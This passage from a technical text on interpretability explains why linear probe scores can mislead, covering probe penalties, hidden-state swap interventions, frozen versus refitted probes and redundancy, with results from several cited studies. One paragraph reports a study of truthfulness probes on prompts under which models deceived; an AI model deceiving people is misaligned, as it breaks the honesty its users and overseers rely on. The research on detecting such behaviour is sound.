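where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance in any sample, typically σ × σ_target / √n. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about σ_target / (σ√n), which grows as the component's variance shrinks.

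Suppose n is 8,000 and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An unrelated component with σ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with σ = 0.001 gets about 11. A useful component with σ = 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. The probe's direction then points mostly along a component that hardly varies, so swapping values along that direction changes almost nothing. With λ/n = 0.01, the weight of 11 drops to 0.001, while the useful component's weight stays close to 0.5.

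Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They swapped the component along each direction between two people and compared the decade the model then predicted with the source person's decade. The target has a variance of 1, so R² follows from the published errors:

| Direction | R² on all data | Held-out R² | Squared error after swap (decades²) | Angle to DAS direction |
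|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.31 | – | 6.4 | 0° |

Without a swap, the error is also 13.7, so the unpenalised probe's direction has no measurable effect. Swapping along the best single direction still leaves a typical error of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without a swap. Some of that error may come from birth years the model never learned.

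The worse probe had the higher held-out error here, but not in a second experiment with a small transformer that predicts sequences generated by a hidden Markov model. In that experiment, the unpenalised probe's held-out error was 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for the penalised probe, but steering with the unpenalised probe had virtually no effect.

They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention rather than by the prediction error. This is compatible with the advice of Li, Zheng and colleagues to use no penalty, because an unpenalised probe is better for detecting information with little variance, while a penalised one is usually safer for choosing an edit.

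The theory covers only linear probes, but an MLP's first layer could also put large weights on directions with little variance. Weight decay should discourage this, unless the researcher has first rescaled all principal components to equal variance. After rescaling, the probe can use those directions without large weights, so weight decay no longer penalizes them more than others.

### When even a full swap fails

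Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, report probe scores and intervention results side by side. They gave Qwen3-1.7B long sequences from hidden Markov models and used linear probes to predict the belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They then swapped information between pairs of sequences in three ways:

- the entire hidden state at one layer and position
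- its leading principal components only
- the smallest change that makes the probe predict the other sequence's belief

Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model's top prediction becomes the one that the other sequence's belief implies. All three swaps succeeded at many layers. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even the full swap failed in the first three layers, although the probe's R² was already high there.

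A full swap doesn't depend on the probe's direction, so a bad direction can't explain that failure. More likely, later layers recompute the belief from earlier positions, which the swap left unchanged. The model may not use the early information, or it may hold several copies of it.

Decodability and the effect of swapping differed more clearly for a simpler statistic, the probabilities of the next symbol given only the current one. A probe could decode this statistic well whether the hidden state changed slowly or quickly. Swapping it had almost no effect in the slow case, where a good prediction needs a longer history. In the fast case, where the latest symbol is nearly enough, swapping it worked almost as well as swapping the belief state.

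Dai and colleagues give OLMo-2-1B as another example, because its belief probe has a high R² but the full swap fails entirely. This result is harder to interpret, because a full swap at the last layer and position makes the model's output identical to its output on the other sequence. If accuracy is low even for that swap, OLMo's normal predictions must differ from the ideal ones. That would show that OLMo doesn't turn the belief into good predictions, but it could still use the belief.

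Li, Zheng and colleagues avoid these difficulties by changing the input instead of the hidden state. They built pairs of sequences that differ only in the symbols of the unrewarded variable and measured how much the model's answer changed. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of that variable relevant to the next symbol was still 98% as decodable as before, but the answer responded to it only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model reached nearly the same reward and preserved the full response. Probe scores for this part of the variable would not have distinguished the two models.

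### Measuring the effect on the output

An intervention also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the probe. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, studied a small recurrent world model that learns to predict a simulated pole on a cart. A linear probe on its hidden state detects whether the current observation surprises the model. A count of recent surprises that gives less weight to older ones explains 80% of the variance in the probe's output.

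Aadithiyan removed the probe's direction from the hidden state and compared the effect with removing each of 50 random directions:

| Outcome | Probe's direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probe's score | −0.586 | 0.001 on average |
| Share of decisions to check a real observation that flipped | 0.817 | 0.247 on average |
| Drift of imagined futures from real ones | within the random range | – |
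| Error in reconstructing the next observation | within the random range | – |

Swapping in values from real hidden states changed the probe's score even more, by −0.761. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the model causally uses the direction. Removing the direction a probe reads is bound to change the probe's score, and a random direction in a 256-dimensional space barely overlaps with that direction. The decision to check a real observation also comes from thresholding the probe's score. Half of the effect on the probe remained after ten steps, so the network carries the record of surprise forward, but the two outcomes that don't involve the probe provide no evidence that the model's predictions depend on this record.

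### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe can also fail because the model now encodes the information along different directions. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs with a weaker penalty, the directions for the unrewarded variable rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe frozen after the original training failed on the new model, which alone would have suggested that training had erased the information, but a refitted probe found it intact. Swaps along the old directions transferred 78% to 88% of the effect, compared with 94% to 97% along the refitted ones.

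Often only part of the drop in a probe's score is due to the probe itself. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and a refitted probe's fell to 0.792, so about half of the drop remained after refitting.

Refitting also has a weakness, because the new probe may learn to use different information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared pairs of prompts under which models deceived about equally often. The scores of refitted truthfulness probes differed by a median of 0.335 between the two prompts in a pair, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a frozen probe's scores differed by 0.025. On a changed task, however, frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes scored as high as 1.000.

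A useful compromise is to align the two models' hidden states by running the same inputs through both and fitting a linear map, plus a constant, from the new hidden states to the old ones. The fit uses no labels, so it can't learn the target directly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), this alignment restored the frozen probe's performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the later training had also stretched or mixed directions.

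### When a failed edit proves little

An intervention can fail even if the model uses the number, because the model may store it in several places or restore it after the edit. If a later layer averages three copies, changing one produces only a third of the expected effect. Models restored the edited information in both the Othello experiments and the diffusion steering experiments.

Li, Zheng and colleagues compared a transformer with a recurrent network, which carries all its information about the past in a single state. They swapped the unrewarded variable partway through a sequence and measured the effect on later predictions against the effect the swap would have on an ideal predictor. In the recurrent network, the effect was 99% to 104% of the ideal. In the transformer, it was 37% to 77% two tokens later, even though they had edited every layer at every position up to that point. The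 transformer could still recompute part of the original value from the tokens.

A full swap of the hidden state helps to narrow down the cause, provided the two inputs differ mainly in the number:

| Full swap | Swap along the number's direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Later layers read the number here |
| Works | Fails | The direction is wrong or incomplete, or the model doesn't use the number |
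| Fails | Fails | Later layers get what they need from elsewhere |
| Fails | Works | The edit created an unnatural hidden state |

If redundancy explains why an edit to the hidden state didn't change the output, then changing all the copies of the value at once should change it. Researchers can test this by editing more layers and positions together, or by changing the input so that the original value can't be recovered. If the output stays the same when only the value in the input changes, redundancy can't be the reason.
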